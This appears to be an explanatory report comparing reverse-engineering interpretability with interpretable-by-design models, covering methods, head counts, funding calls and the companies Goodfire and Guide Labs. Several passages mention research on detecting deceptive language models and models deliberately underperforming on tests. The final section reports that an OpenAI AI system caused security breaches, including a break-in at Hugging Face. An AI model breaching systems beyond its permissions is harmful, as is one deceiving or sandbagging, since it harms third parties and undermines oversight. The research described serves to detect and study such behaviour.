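# How research effort is divided between reverse-engineering neural networks and building interpretable ones

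## Two ways to get a model that people can understand

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how a model arrives at its outputs. Most of the models studied are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as a sentence or an x-ray, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called a weight, that is set during training.

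Researchers can get a network that people understand in two ways. They can take an ordinary trained network and work out what it computes, which is called reverse-engineering or mechanistic interpretability. Or they can choose the architecture or training objective beforehand so that people can read some or all of the computation, which gives an interpretable-by-design model. Researchers disagree about whether the first approach should dominate the field. It long has, according to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretable-by-design models.

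### Why a trained network is hard to read

A programmer who writes a tax calculator can point to the line that applies the rate, but a neural network has no such line because nobody wrote its steps. Engineers design the rules of training, and the behaviours emerge from billions of small adjustments to the weights, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Sharkey, Batson and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that in almost all cases, developers do not understand the mechanisms behind what their systems can do.

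Anyone who has the model can look up every weight and every activation (the number a neuron outputs for a given input). *On optimism for interpretability*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, notes this optimistically. But it is hard to know what the numbers mean.

The obvious place to start is the single neuron. If each neuron stood for one thing, a person could label them all and then read the network like a wiring diagram. Some neurons in image models do respond to only one thing, such as curves, but many respond to several, and researchers call these polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites one that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a language-model neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending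 on context.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input that it uses) than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a small network that shows this. It had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features occurred often, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

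In the pentagon, neighbouring directions sit 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers on each neighbour at about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. It registers as a negative number on the two far directions, and the network's final step turns those negatives into zero. The false 0.31 is interference, which does little harm because rare features seldom occur together. But each of the two stored numbers mixes several features, as a polysemantic neuron does. Larger networks can store far more features this way, because although a space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* perpendicular directions, the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

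Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues left open whether superposition accurately describes what networks do or is just a useful way to think about them. Most of the tools below assume something like superposition.

### Finding a circuit in an existing model

To reverse-engineer a network, researchers take it apart, guess what each part does, and test the guesses, roughly as they would with an engine. The standard small example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary".

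They traced the behaviour backwards from the output and found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads are mainly responsible for it. An attention head is a component that carries information from one word's position to another's. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to shift attention away from "John". A last group copies the remaining name into the output. A circuit is a set of components like this, together with the connections through which they produce a particular behaviour.

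Researchers show that a part of a network matters by switching it off and seeing what changes, a method called ablation. The crude version sets the part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the output's usual average value, and zero is arbitrary. So they replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is present but not that there is one.

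A faithfulness test then checks whether the explanation describes the computation that produced the output. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. The full GPT-2 small model scored "Mary" above "John" by 3.56 on average, in the raw units that the model converts into probabilities. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, keeping 87% of the performance.

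It is easy to read too much into that figure. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that copy the name, performance dropped by only 5% because previously inactive heads took over. A cruder circuit without these backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the better circuit that included them. They therefore added a harder test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to still behave alike when the same parts are removed from both. Random removals revealed no problem, but a deliberate search found removals that made the two differ by up to 3.09, nearly the whole of the original effect.

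Wang and colleagues did use the circuit to predict that repeating both names would confuse the model, if it works by discarding the repeated name. When they added a sentence in which Mary had a good day, GPT-2 small preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They conceded that a person could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

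Running the ablation in both directions is a stronger check. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how the same model continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any sensible ending is above 32. Their score was the probability on valid years minus the probability on invalid ones. When they fed the real start year to their circuit and a dummy year, 01, to the rest of the model, 89.5% of the original score survived, so the circuit was mostly sufficient for the task. When they swapped the inputs, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model now gave invalid years more probability than valid ones, so the circuit was also necessary.

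Even so, a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the sentences used to test it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an automatic method picked out 5% of GPT-2's connections using two-person sentences like the one about Mary and John. The circuit scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Researchers still use the names task as a test case, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because they now know so much about it.

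Attention heads made tolerable units for that problem, but heads can be polysemantic too. For larger models researchers usually look for better units first, most often with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on the activations of the one they want to understand. Its first layer turns a vector of activations into a very long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its second layer rebuilds the original vector by adding up one fixed direction per active feature:

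activations ≈ *f*₁ × direction₁ + *f*₂ × direction₂ + …

Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. A person or another model then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the directions of these features should match the ones the network uses.

The rebuilt activations never match the real ones exactly. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment with a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so the features leave out a good deal of what GPT-4 does.

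### Building named concepts into the model

The basic interpretable-by-design model for a task like medical imaging is the concept bottleneck. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues used it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) to grade arthritis from knee x-rays. One network, *g*, takes the x-ray, *x*, and estimates ten clinical quantities that radiologists already use, such as the narrowing of the joint space and the presence of bone spurs. A second network, *f*, receives only those ten numbers and predicts the severity grade. The prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)), so the x-ray can affect the grade only through these named concepts.

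Unlike an ordinary network, this design lets a radiologist correct the number for "bone spur" when she sees that the supposed spur is a smudge on the image, and the grade changes accordingly. She can also set the joint space to normal and see what the model would have predicted. The result shows what the model's prediction depends on, not what causes arthritis.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task. Its typical error was 0.418 on the grading scale, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On a second task, identifying 200 species of birds in photographs, the best bottleneck model, which used 112 attributes such as wing colour, misclassified 19.9% of photographs and the ordinary network 17.5%. Koh and colleagues also tried to read the concepts out of the ordinary networks after training. For the x-rays, this gave an error of 0.68 on the concepts, compared with about 0.53 for the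 bottleneck models, so an ordinary network does not necessarily represent the doctor's concepts in a form that a simple readout can find.

The design requires someone to label the training examples with the concepts, which is feasible for knee x-rays but much less so for all the topics people write about. It also makes only part of the model understandable. In the x-ray system, *g* is an ordinary image network, so a person can see that the model detected a bone spur and how much that affected its output, but not how it detected the spur from the pixels.

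Concept bottlenecks are one of many such designs. Decision trees and linear models are much older and simple enough to read in full. For language models, Gao and colleagues sort the newer designs into five families, which include networks made of separate modules and networks that keep most of their connections switched off. To count a model as one of these designs, they require its readable parts to lie on the path of the computation, so that changing those parts directly changes the output. A sparse autoencoder added afterwards doesn't meet this requirement, since the original model runs without it. A bottleneck with a side channel that carries some unnamed information to the output still qualifies, though its explanations are less complete.

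### Work that belongs to both

Some projects combine both approaches. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models with almost all weights at zero, which makes the circuits small enough to read. By the path test, these models are interpretable by design. The researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the strongest systems, and they built them partly to explain ordinary models. They trained some sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with learned translations, called bridges, between the activations of the two.

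Reverse-engineering also contributes to building models. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes a growing practice of using findings from reverse-engineering to edit, steer or redesign models. A team that uses an interpretability tool during training to push an ordinary model away from an unwanted feature is shaping the model as well as studying it. The review by Sharkey and colleagues shows how hard it is to classify work as one approach or the other. Its introduction treats interpretability by design as a separate thread of research, but it later discusses intrinsically interpretable models under the first step of reverse-engineering.

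The least misleading way to count projects that combine the two approaches is to put them in a third, mixed class. Work is reverse-engineering if people mean to use an ordinary model and the analysis comes after training. It is interpretable by design if they mean to use the readable model itself. It is mixed if researchers train a readable model in order to study ordinary ones, or use interpretability tools to shape the training of an ordinary one. Without this rule, whoever is counting can credit the same project to whichever side they prefer.

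### What counts as effort, and who gets counted

"Effort" can mean people, money, compute or the attention of the best researchers, and these need not be split the same way. Head counts usually use full-time equivalents (FTEs), each equal to one person working full time. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts both organisations and FTEs in technical AI safety, and interpretability is among the three largest categories. Even these two closely related measures have grown at different rates since 2010, with the number of organisations rising about 24% a year and the number of FTEs 21%.

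The split in compute is likely to diverge further. A student can trace a circuit in GPT-2 small on very little hardware. Training sparse autoencoders for a large model takes much more, because each layer needs its own dictionary, typically with more parameters than the layer it explains. Building a readable language model from scratch requires a full training run. A team of ten doing this could use more compute than a hundred people tracing circuits, yet add little to a head count. Attention is even harder to measure, but it determines which approach the next cohort of researchers takes up. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) quotes a Cornell Tech professor as saying that mechanistic interpretability is what most excites researchers who have not yet started a doctorate.

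The categories are loose too. In a review of AI safety research covering the year to November 2025, people and projects can appear under several headings, and a research agenda is sometimes held together by "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", according to the review's *Methodology* page.

The history of interpretability's research communities matters a good deal, and Saphra and Wiegreffe recount it. Researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers process human language, had been publishing analyses of neural networks' internals since at least 2016. They had their own workshop from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020. That year Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image models, to distinguish it from methods that only highlight the pixels a decision depends on. Some of the researchers involved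 moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models, which the natural language processing community was already studying with similar aims and methods.

The two groups had little contact. Many newcomers came from outside the field because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding it would help. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and seldom published in academic venues. Members of the older community complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing work, but many later adopted the new label as it attracted grants and students.

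Saphra and Wiegreffe count at least four current meanings of "mechanistic". It can refer to research that establishes causal mechanisms inside a network, any research that looks inside one, work by members of the newer community, or interpretability research in general. They distinguished the communities by researchers' professional connections and backgrounds rather than their methods.

Estimates of how the field divides its effort depend on what is counted. A count that starts from AI safety organisations and forums will easily find the newer reverse-engineering community, but will probably miss many university researchers who build concept bottlenecks for medicine or vision and have never thought of themselves as working on AI safety. It will make reverse-engineering look more dominant than it is across machine learning as a whole. A count that includes every explanation produced after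 training defines reverse-engineering too broadly, because it includes popular tools that only perturb a model's inputs and observe the outputs, without examining its internals.

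## How researchers and grant money are divided

Nobody keeps a register of interpretability researchers, so any figure for the split is an estimate. The most usable head count is in Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, from September 2025, which covers all the technical AI safety organisations he could find. He counted about 620 active full-time equivalents in 68 organisations, then corrected this to 604 in 67 after a reader noticed a duplicate organisation.

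McAleese searched the web for organisations, partly with an AI research tool. He then made what he called "an intuitive guess" at each one's size, based on its team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its recent output. He put each organisation in one category, even if it does several kinds of research. He also assumed that each had always been its present size, so his data, which go back to 2010, can't show how the balance between the two approaches has changed.

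### The 30-to-1 ratio

McAleese put ten organisations in the category "interpretability". Anthropic has 40 FTEs, Goodfire 29, Transluce 15, David Bau's academic group 12, Timaeus 8, Max Tegmark's academic group 5, Tilde 5, Guide Labs 4, Simplex 2 and Decode Research 2. The total is 122, about a fifth of the field, and more than half are at Anthropic or Goodfire. Only Guide Labs, a start-up that builds language models meant to be readable, works mainly on interpretable-by-design models. The other nine have 118 FTEs, about 30 times as many as Guide Labs.

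The least certain number is the 4, which is McAleese's guess at how many people work at Guide Labs. The ratio would be 20 to 1 if the true number were 6, and 59 to 1 if it were 2. The 118 is also loose, because it includes everyone in his count who doesn't work at Guide Labs. Timaeus is one example. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research's annual survey of the field, lists it under the study of how structure forms during training, which is different from tracing circuits in a finished model.

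Anthropic's 40 are probably not all interpretability researchers. Arb Research lists interpretability as one of 13 safety-related teams at the company. When a reader asked McAleese why his figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so low, he replied that he was including teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. Anthropic gives no head count on its interpretability team's page, but its research site lists 35 posts by that team and 50 by the alignment team. This is a crude measure, but it suggests that interpretability is not most of Anthropic's safety research. If half of the 40 do other work, the ratio is about 25 to 1. If Anthropic is left out, it is about 20 to 1.

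Counting interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI would instead raise the reverse-engineering share. McAleese filed DeepMind's 30 FTEs under miscellaneous safety research and OpenAI's 15 under the safety of language models, but both companies have interpretability teams. Adding all 45 to the reverse-engineering side would make the ratio 41 to 1. That is too high, because most of these people do other work, and some of OpenAI's interpretability researchers built the weight-sparse models described earlier, which belong in the mixed class.

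The missing academic groups matter far more. McAleese's list omits Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University, though she is among the best-known advocates of interpretable-by-design models. The academic groups he did include mostly have between 3 and 15 FTEs. Adding a group of ten to the interpretable-by-design side would raise its total from 4 to 14 and cut the ratio from 30 to 8. He also left out academics on the other side, such as Yonatan Belinkov, whom Arb Research names under reverse-engineering, but ten more people there would only raise the total from 118 to 128.

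Several readers told McAleese that his numbers were generally too low. One thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which McAleese had counted as 10 FTEs, put its technical staff at about 18. McAleese's figure for 2016 had also risen from under 50 in his previous count to over 100, at least partly because he changed his method. The earlier version assumed that organisations started with one person and grew steadily, while the new one gives them their present size from the start, which inflates the figures for early years. Another reader inferred from the increase that McAleese might still be missing enough people to raise the total by 50–100%, but the change of method weakens that inference. An undercount affects the ratio only if it is uneven. Doubling both counts gives 236 to 8, which is still about 30 to 1.

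The table shows how far each correction could move the ratio. The academic groups in the last three rows are hypothetical.

| Assumption | Reverse-engineering and related FTEs | Interpretable-by-design FTEs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's figures as they stand | 118 | 4 | 30 to 1 |
| Half of Anthropic's 40 do other work | 98 | 4 | 25 to 1 |
| Anthropic left out entirely | 78 | 4 | 20 to 1 |
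| All of DeepMind's and OpenAI's 45 added | 163 | 4 | 41 to 1 |
| One interpretable-by-design academic group of ten added | 118 | 14 | 8 to 1 |
| Five such groups added | 118 | 54 | 2 to 1 |
| Five academic groups of ten added on each side | 168 | 54 | 3 to 1 |

Among organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, roughly 20 to 40 times as many people work on reverse-engineering neural networks as on building interpretable ones. For machine learning as a whole, the ratio could easily be in single digits, but McAleese's data aren't enough to determine it.

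### Counting by research agenda

Arb Research estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) by line of research rather than by organisation. It estimated 100 to 200 for reverse-engineering, 50 to 100 for sparse coding (mostly work on sparse autoencoders), 30 to 60 for "pragmatic" interpretability (applying light tools to particular safety problems), 10 to 50 for detectors of lies and deception, and 10 to 30 for working out what fine-tuning changes inside a model.

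The headings overlap, so adding these ranges together would be wrong. The ranges are also rough, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. Still, McAleese's 118 is near the bottom of the range for reverse-engineering alone. If the top of that range is right and Guide Labs has 4 people, the ratio between the two is 50 to 1.

Interpretable-by-design work is harder to count because Arb Research sorts much of it by purpose. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, whose title describes a way of building readable models, is one of 19 outputs under "other interpretability". Gradient routing, a training method that confines what a network learns about a topic to a chosen part of it, is listed under unlearning, which tries to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Arb Research estimated that 10 to 50 FTEs work on unlearning. If ten of them are building models with a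 readable layout, counting them as interpretable-by-design researchers would change the ratio as much as adding the missing academic group would.

The review also lists the year's main outputs, 33 under reverse-engineering and 44 under sparse coding. These counts are a better guide to activity than to the number of researchers, because one student can produce a paper on sparse autoencoders in a few months. They also come from a search of alignment papers and the Alignment Forum, so they share the bias described earlier towards the newer reverse-engineering community.

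None of these teams is large relative to its company. Safety staff of all kinds make up less than 5% of employees at each of the five big developers that Arb Research profiled. Google DeepMind advertised for people to join a new team applying interpretability to practical problems, which was to start with two members and work alongside the existing mechanistic interpretability team.

The training of new researchers favours reverse-engineering too. Neel Nanda, who leads that existing team, has mentored about 50 alumni of MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, according to its profile *Neel Nanda*. That is about twelve times McAleese's figure for all of Guide Labs, though alumni are not current staff and some will have moved on to other things. But a student who wants to work on interpretability can find a mentor like Nanda much more easily than one who builds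 readable language models. Since mid-2024, Nanda's own interests have shifted from complete reverse-engineering towards using what researchers can already find inside models for monitoring and other safety work.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted to fund

Calls for proposals show what kinds of research funders wanted more of. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough.

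Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas. Eight have a star, which means that the funder was especially eager to support them. Three have a dagger, which means that it would set a high bar. Seven of the 21 form a group called model transparency, and a companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes the projects it had in mind. By the definitions used so far, they divide like this:

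| Area | Mark | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques, meaning practical uses of a model's internals | Star | Reverse-engineering |
| Activation monitoring | None | Reverse-engineering, loosely |
| Finding feature representations | None | Reverse-engineering |
| Toy models for interpretability | None | Mostly reverse-engineering, some mixed |
| Interpretability benchmarks | None | Reverse-engineering |
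| Externalizing reasoning | None | Interpretable by design |
| More transparent architectures | Dagger | Interpretable by design, some mixed |

Activation monitoring trains a simple detector, called a probe, on a model's activations to detect when the model is doing something harmful. It belongs on the reverse-engineering side because the model is an ordinary one, but a probe can work without anyone knowing how the model computes its answer. Externalizing reasoning means training a small language model that can do little in one pass through its layers but much more when it writes out long chains of reasoning. People can read this reasoning, so the training objective makes part of the computation visible, though the layers stay as opaque as before.

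An eighth area, outside the transparency group, also has a star. It uses the structure of a model's activations to estimate the probability of a harmful output that is too rare to find by sampling. Open Philanthropy grouped it with approaches that seek the benefits of interpretability without a detailed understanding of the model.

Only the area for more transparent architectures was mainly about redesigning the network itself. Open Philanthropy was open to a wide range of designs, from small changes to a standard language model that make it slightly easier to read, to designs that are much more readable but further from anything a frontier developer would use. Its suggestions included:

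- removing superposition, or dividing the network into modules that each have an understandable job;
- training the network to do as much of its computation as possible in the early layers, so that the late layers contain only the more sophisticated circuits;
- replacing parts of the network with questions in plain English about the input, whose answers feed into the next layer.

It thought that the projects with plain-English questions, as it then imagined them, would probably cost too much to train.

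Applicants could begin with toy models, but the project had to aim for a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small open-weight model with about 70 million parameters. They then had to check that the new model was easier to interpret than a conventional one, for instance by applying an established technique to both. Rewriting a component in English or as a logic circuit would not count as significant progress by itself, since one can describe a matrix multiplication in English without understanding what it is for.

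Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the dagger. It thought the area was promising in principle but had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and it admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It advised anyone considering several areas to choose a different one.

The first reason is a fairly damning judgement of the research, though the guide doesn't give the track record behind it. The second is about the funder. Open Philanthropy said that its 21 areas leaned towards those its evaluators knew and were not meant as a list of the most important ones. If most people in the field do reverse-engineering, a funder that hires from the field will be better at judging reverse-engineering proposals, and its grants will then train more people to do the same work. The other two daggers marked conceptual research on the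 risks of powerful AI and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence, where it is also hard to tell from a proposal whether the work will succeed.

The call is not a strong endorsement of reverse-engineering either. Open Philanthropy starred applications of interpretability because practical uses had so far been limited and had seldom beaten methods that ignore a model's internals. It did not star finding feature representations, the topic closest to the traditional core of the field, and it asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders there because so many people were already working on sparse autoencoders.

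The $40 million was also a single planned sum for all 21 areas, most of which have nothing to do with interpretability. The marks show preferences but not how many dollars went to each approach. Those preferences may also change. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a fellowship with the grantmaker, lists drafting part of a future call as a possible task.

### Newer calls and public money

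The 2026 calls from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, are more specific about what interpretability should achieve. Its pilot programme on interpretability, which had a May 2026 deadline, offered $300,000 to $1 million per project over one to three years. Applicants had to propose ways to detect deceptive behaviour in language models, steer models away from it, or put such methods to use. Their tools had to outperform methods without access to the model's weights. Schmidt Sciences said that signs of meaningful progress could lead to a significantly larger investment.

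Those terms do not exclude teams that build interpretable models. Schmidt Sciences listed fine-tuning a model to make it easier to monitor among the methods it expected to see, and it mentioned training models to report their own goals. But it defined deception partly by a contradiction between a model's output and what the model internally represents as true, and it asked for tools that work in realistic use. A team with a new architecture would first have to train a model capable of deception worth studying, on a budget of at most $1 million plus whatever compute the funder supplied, while a team with a probe could start on an existing open-weight model in the first week. The exclusions affect both approaches. Schmidt Sciences ruled out work on better sparse autoencoders that doesn't test whether they help with monitoring or steering, and work on transparent reasoning for human-AI collaboration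 that doesn't also address deception.

The funder has also described a competition between red teams and blue teams, in which the blue teams must find deceptive behaviour that they don't know about in advance. This is a fairer test than most published ones, because researchers who know what they are looking for can often find a feature that seems to match it. A broader call, Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI programme, offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million in another. It covers understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI systems, which leaves more room for projects that must train their own models.

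Arb Research's review also names public funders, without giving amounts. It lists the UK AI Security Institute among the funders of lie and deception detectors, and the US National Science Foundation among the funders of attempts to extract knowledge that doesn't appear in a model's outputs. Both kinds of work mostly analyze models that others have already trained. The UK institute also does some of this work, looking inside models for signs that they are deliberately underperforming on tests, although McAleese counted all 50 of its FTEs under evaluations. Arb Research lists the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly", including the frontier developers, who pay for it from their own research budgets.

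## Which route interpretability companies have chosen

The clearest commercial comparison is between Goodfire and Guide Labs. Goodfire began by selling tools for understanding existing models, while Guide Labs trains its own models to be understandable. Goodfire has announced $207 million of funding, about 22 times Guide Labs' $9.3 million.

The gap is recent, and Guide Labs' first round was actually larger than Goodfire's:

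| Announced | Company | Amount | Lead investor | Goodfire's total to Guide Labs' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Goodfire | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | – |
| November 2024 | Guide Labs | $9.3 million | Initialized Capital | 0.8 to 1 |
| April 2025 | Goodfire | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | 6 to 1 |
| February 2026 | Goodfire | $150 million | B Capital | 22 to 1 |

Guide Labs may have raised more since then. Posts on its *Our Blog* page up to 29 October 2026 mention no later round, but private companies don't have to announce one. When McAleese counted staff in September 2025, Goodfire had raised about six times as much money as Guide Labs and had about seven times as many people, so the money per person was similar. Most of the present gap comes from Goodfire's February 2026 round, which valued the company at $1.25 billion.

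### Goodfire's tools for existing models

Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, previously founded the recruiting start-up RippleMatch, and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, was RippleMatch's founding engineer. Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) described the company's plan to let developers look inside a model and edit its behaviour directly, a bit like "brain surgery", so that they would need less retraining and less trial and error with prompts.

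Goodfire's first product was Ember, which it described as a "universal, model-agnostic platform" in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. It now sells a successor, Silico, a workspace for training and debugging models with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on them, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*. Silico costs enterprise customers $1,000 a month per seat, according to *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Balsam. Goodfire's engineers also work with customers on research projects, which can easily cost seven figures. A single $1 million project brings in as much as about 83 seats rented for a year, so a handful of projects could bring in more than the software does.

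Many of the named customers and partners are scientific organisations with their own models. Goodfire has worked with the Arc Institute on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and with Radical AI on materials science. It described its collaboration with the Mayo Clinic as reverse-engineering genomics models to find out what biology they had learned.

One of Goodfire's first customers was Prima Mente, a healthcare start-up whose model detects Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA. Goodfire's researchers found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments, which the existing literature had not linked to diagnosis, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model, though knowing what one model relies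 on does not yet give doctors a test they can use. The finding still shows why scientists make good customers. A biologist may want the explanation more than the predictions, while a bank may accept not knowing how its model works as long as the model does its job.

The founders chose this route because they think ordinary models are understandable. "We reject the idea that AI needs to be a black box," Ho wrote in Goodfire's post on optimism. Goodfire's February 2026 funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, reports "deep, intricate structure inside of models wherever we look". If that is right, researchers need to get better at reading the architecture everyone already uses, not replace it.

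### Guide Labs' readable models

Julius Adebayo, the co-founder and chief executive of Guide Labs, thinks this structure can't be relied on. Ordinary training rewards a model for correct outputs but doesn't constrain how it organises information internally. The model may represent the same concept in several ways, and a tool applied afterwards can't identify which of them matters. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) compares using such tools to reading tea leaves.

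He came to this view after years of publishing on the failures of such tools. In one test he describes, researchers randomised the last layer of an image model and ran fifteen popular methods for showing which parts of a picture the model's output depends on. The methods still produced plausible pictures, even though part of the model was broken.

When Guide Labs announced its seed round, it argued on practical grounds that "you cannot reliably debug, align, and trust a model you don't understand", and concluded that interpretability has to shape the architecture, training data and training procedure from the start. The founders had made a similar pitch in March 2024 in their launch post on the site of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator (2024), where they promised explanations that would show which part of a prompt had caused an error and which training examples were responsible.

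In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and named concepts built into its computation, which anyone can download. In June, it introduced Clarity, a chatbot that runs on a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions. So far, Clarity is a research preview offered by invitation. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes how it differs from other chatbots. Users can click on a piece of the answer to see which concepts the model used to generate it and which training passages are most similar to it. They can also use a button to turn a concept up or down. At launch, Clarity could not yet show which parts of the prompt had mattered most, which was the first feature promised in the 2024 pitch.

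Plant and Guo's main business example is hiring. They asked Clarity to describe a computer scientist and got a very male-centred answer. When they suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral, and they said this gave them more confidence in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. That conclusion seems premature, because a model can avoid the word "he" and still rank women's applications lower, and they didn't test whether this one does. The similar training passages also need careful interpretation, because a passage can resemble an answer without having caused it.

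Guide Labs is looking for companies that want interpretable models for their own fields, but the Clarity launch post doesn't name any that have signed up. The company gives Steerling-8B away, so it presumably expects to make money from building these custom models.

### Why tools are easier to sell

A company that already runs a model can try Goodfire's tools without replacing it, and only has to decide whether what they find is worth the fee. A Guide Labs customer has to switch models, so the new model must be both interpretable and good enough for the job. Adebayo reports that Steerling-8B performs in the range of models trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much data, which is a good result for a small company. But a buyer will probably compare it with the best model it can rent, however much data that model was trained on.

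Tools also reach the market sooner than new models. Goodfire's *Blog* lists a post on Ember from December 2024, four months after the seed round. Guide Labs released Steerling-8B about 15 months after announcing its funding, and Clarity three months after that. Goodfire can also work on better models that others pay to train, whereas Guide Labs has to compete with them.

The market for reverse-engineering tools is limited to customers with access to a model's activations. This excludes companies that rent a closed model over the internet, and leaves model developers, organisations that train their own scientific models, and users of open-weight models. The third group can use the sparse autoencoders that Goodfire released in January 2025 for two of Meta's open-weight Llama models.

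Guide Labs' best prospects may be buyers who have to justify their decisions. The company mentions medical diagnosis, job applicant screening and home loans in its seed announcement. A lender that must tell people why it refused them might accept a somewhat weaker model if an auditor could check the reasons. This is plausible, but I would not put much weight on it until such buyers appear. Many loan decisions depend on a few dozen numbers, which a lender can already handle with a linear model or a decision tree. The market for a readable language model is in tasks where the evidence is text, such as medical notes or job applications.

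### Goodfire's partial change of route

Goodfire has moved some way towards building models. In 2024 it promised customers less retraining, but by February 2026 it was starting to put more effort into training models, because the usual method "seems broken to us". Goodfire says developers using that method feed a model a large amount of data and watch the overall scores, mostly without knowing what changed inside the model or why. In an essay published on Goodfire's site the same day, McGrath argued that scientific understanding has usually led to better ways of building a technology, and that AI is an anomaly because it has advanced so far without that understanding.

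Goodfire wants to use interpretability to tell a model more precisely what to learn. The company says it halved one language model's hallucinations (made-up statements) by using interpretability during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs. In another project, according to Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model*, feedback from a materials model's internals led it to generate about 30% more viable candidates. One objection, raised in the LessWrong post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, is that training against an interpretability tool eventually makes the tool less reliable.

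Under the counting rule used earlier, this work belongs in the mixed class. Counting all of Goodfire's February 2026 funding round in that class would lower the funding ratio between the two routes from 22:1 to about 6:1. That would overcorrect, because Goodfire is also spending the money on its platform and on basic research.

In the same announcement, Goodfire invited a few organisations to become partners for "custom, interpretable, frontier models". It didn't say what would make these models interpretable. If their computation passes through the readable parts, the models will be interpretable by design, and Goodfire will be offering much the same thing as Guide Labs. They won't be interpretable by design if Goodfire applies its existing tools to an ordinary model during training.

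Adebayo's position is closer to Goodfire's than his remark about tea leaves suggests. He doesn't object to reverse-engineering as an aim, but he thinks tools become reliable only when their users understand how the model was trained and, ideally, can intervene in that training. Goodfire now wants to do both. The two still disagree about how much of a model's structure people should fix in advance.

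### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff were trying to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, and OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion. That is over four times Goodfire's valuation in February.

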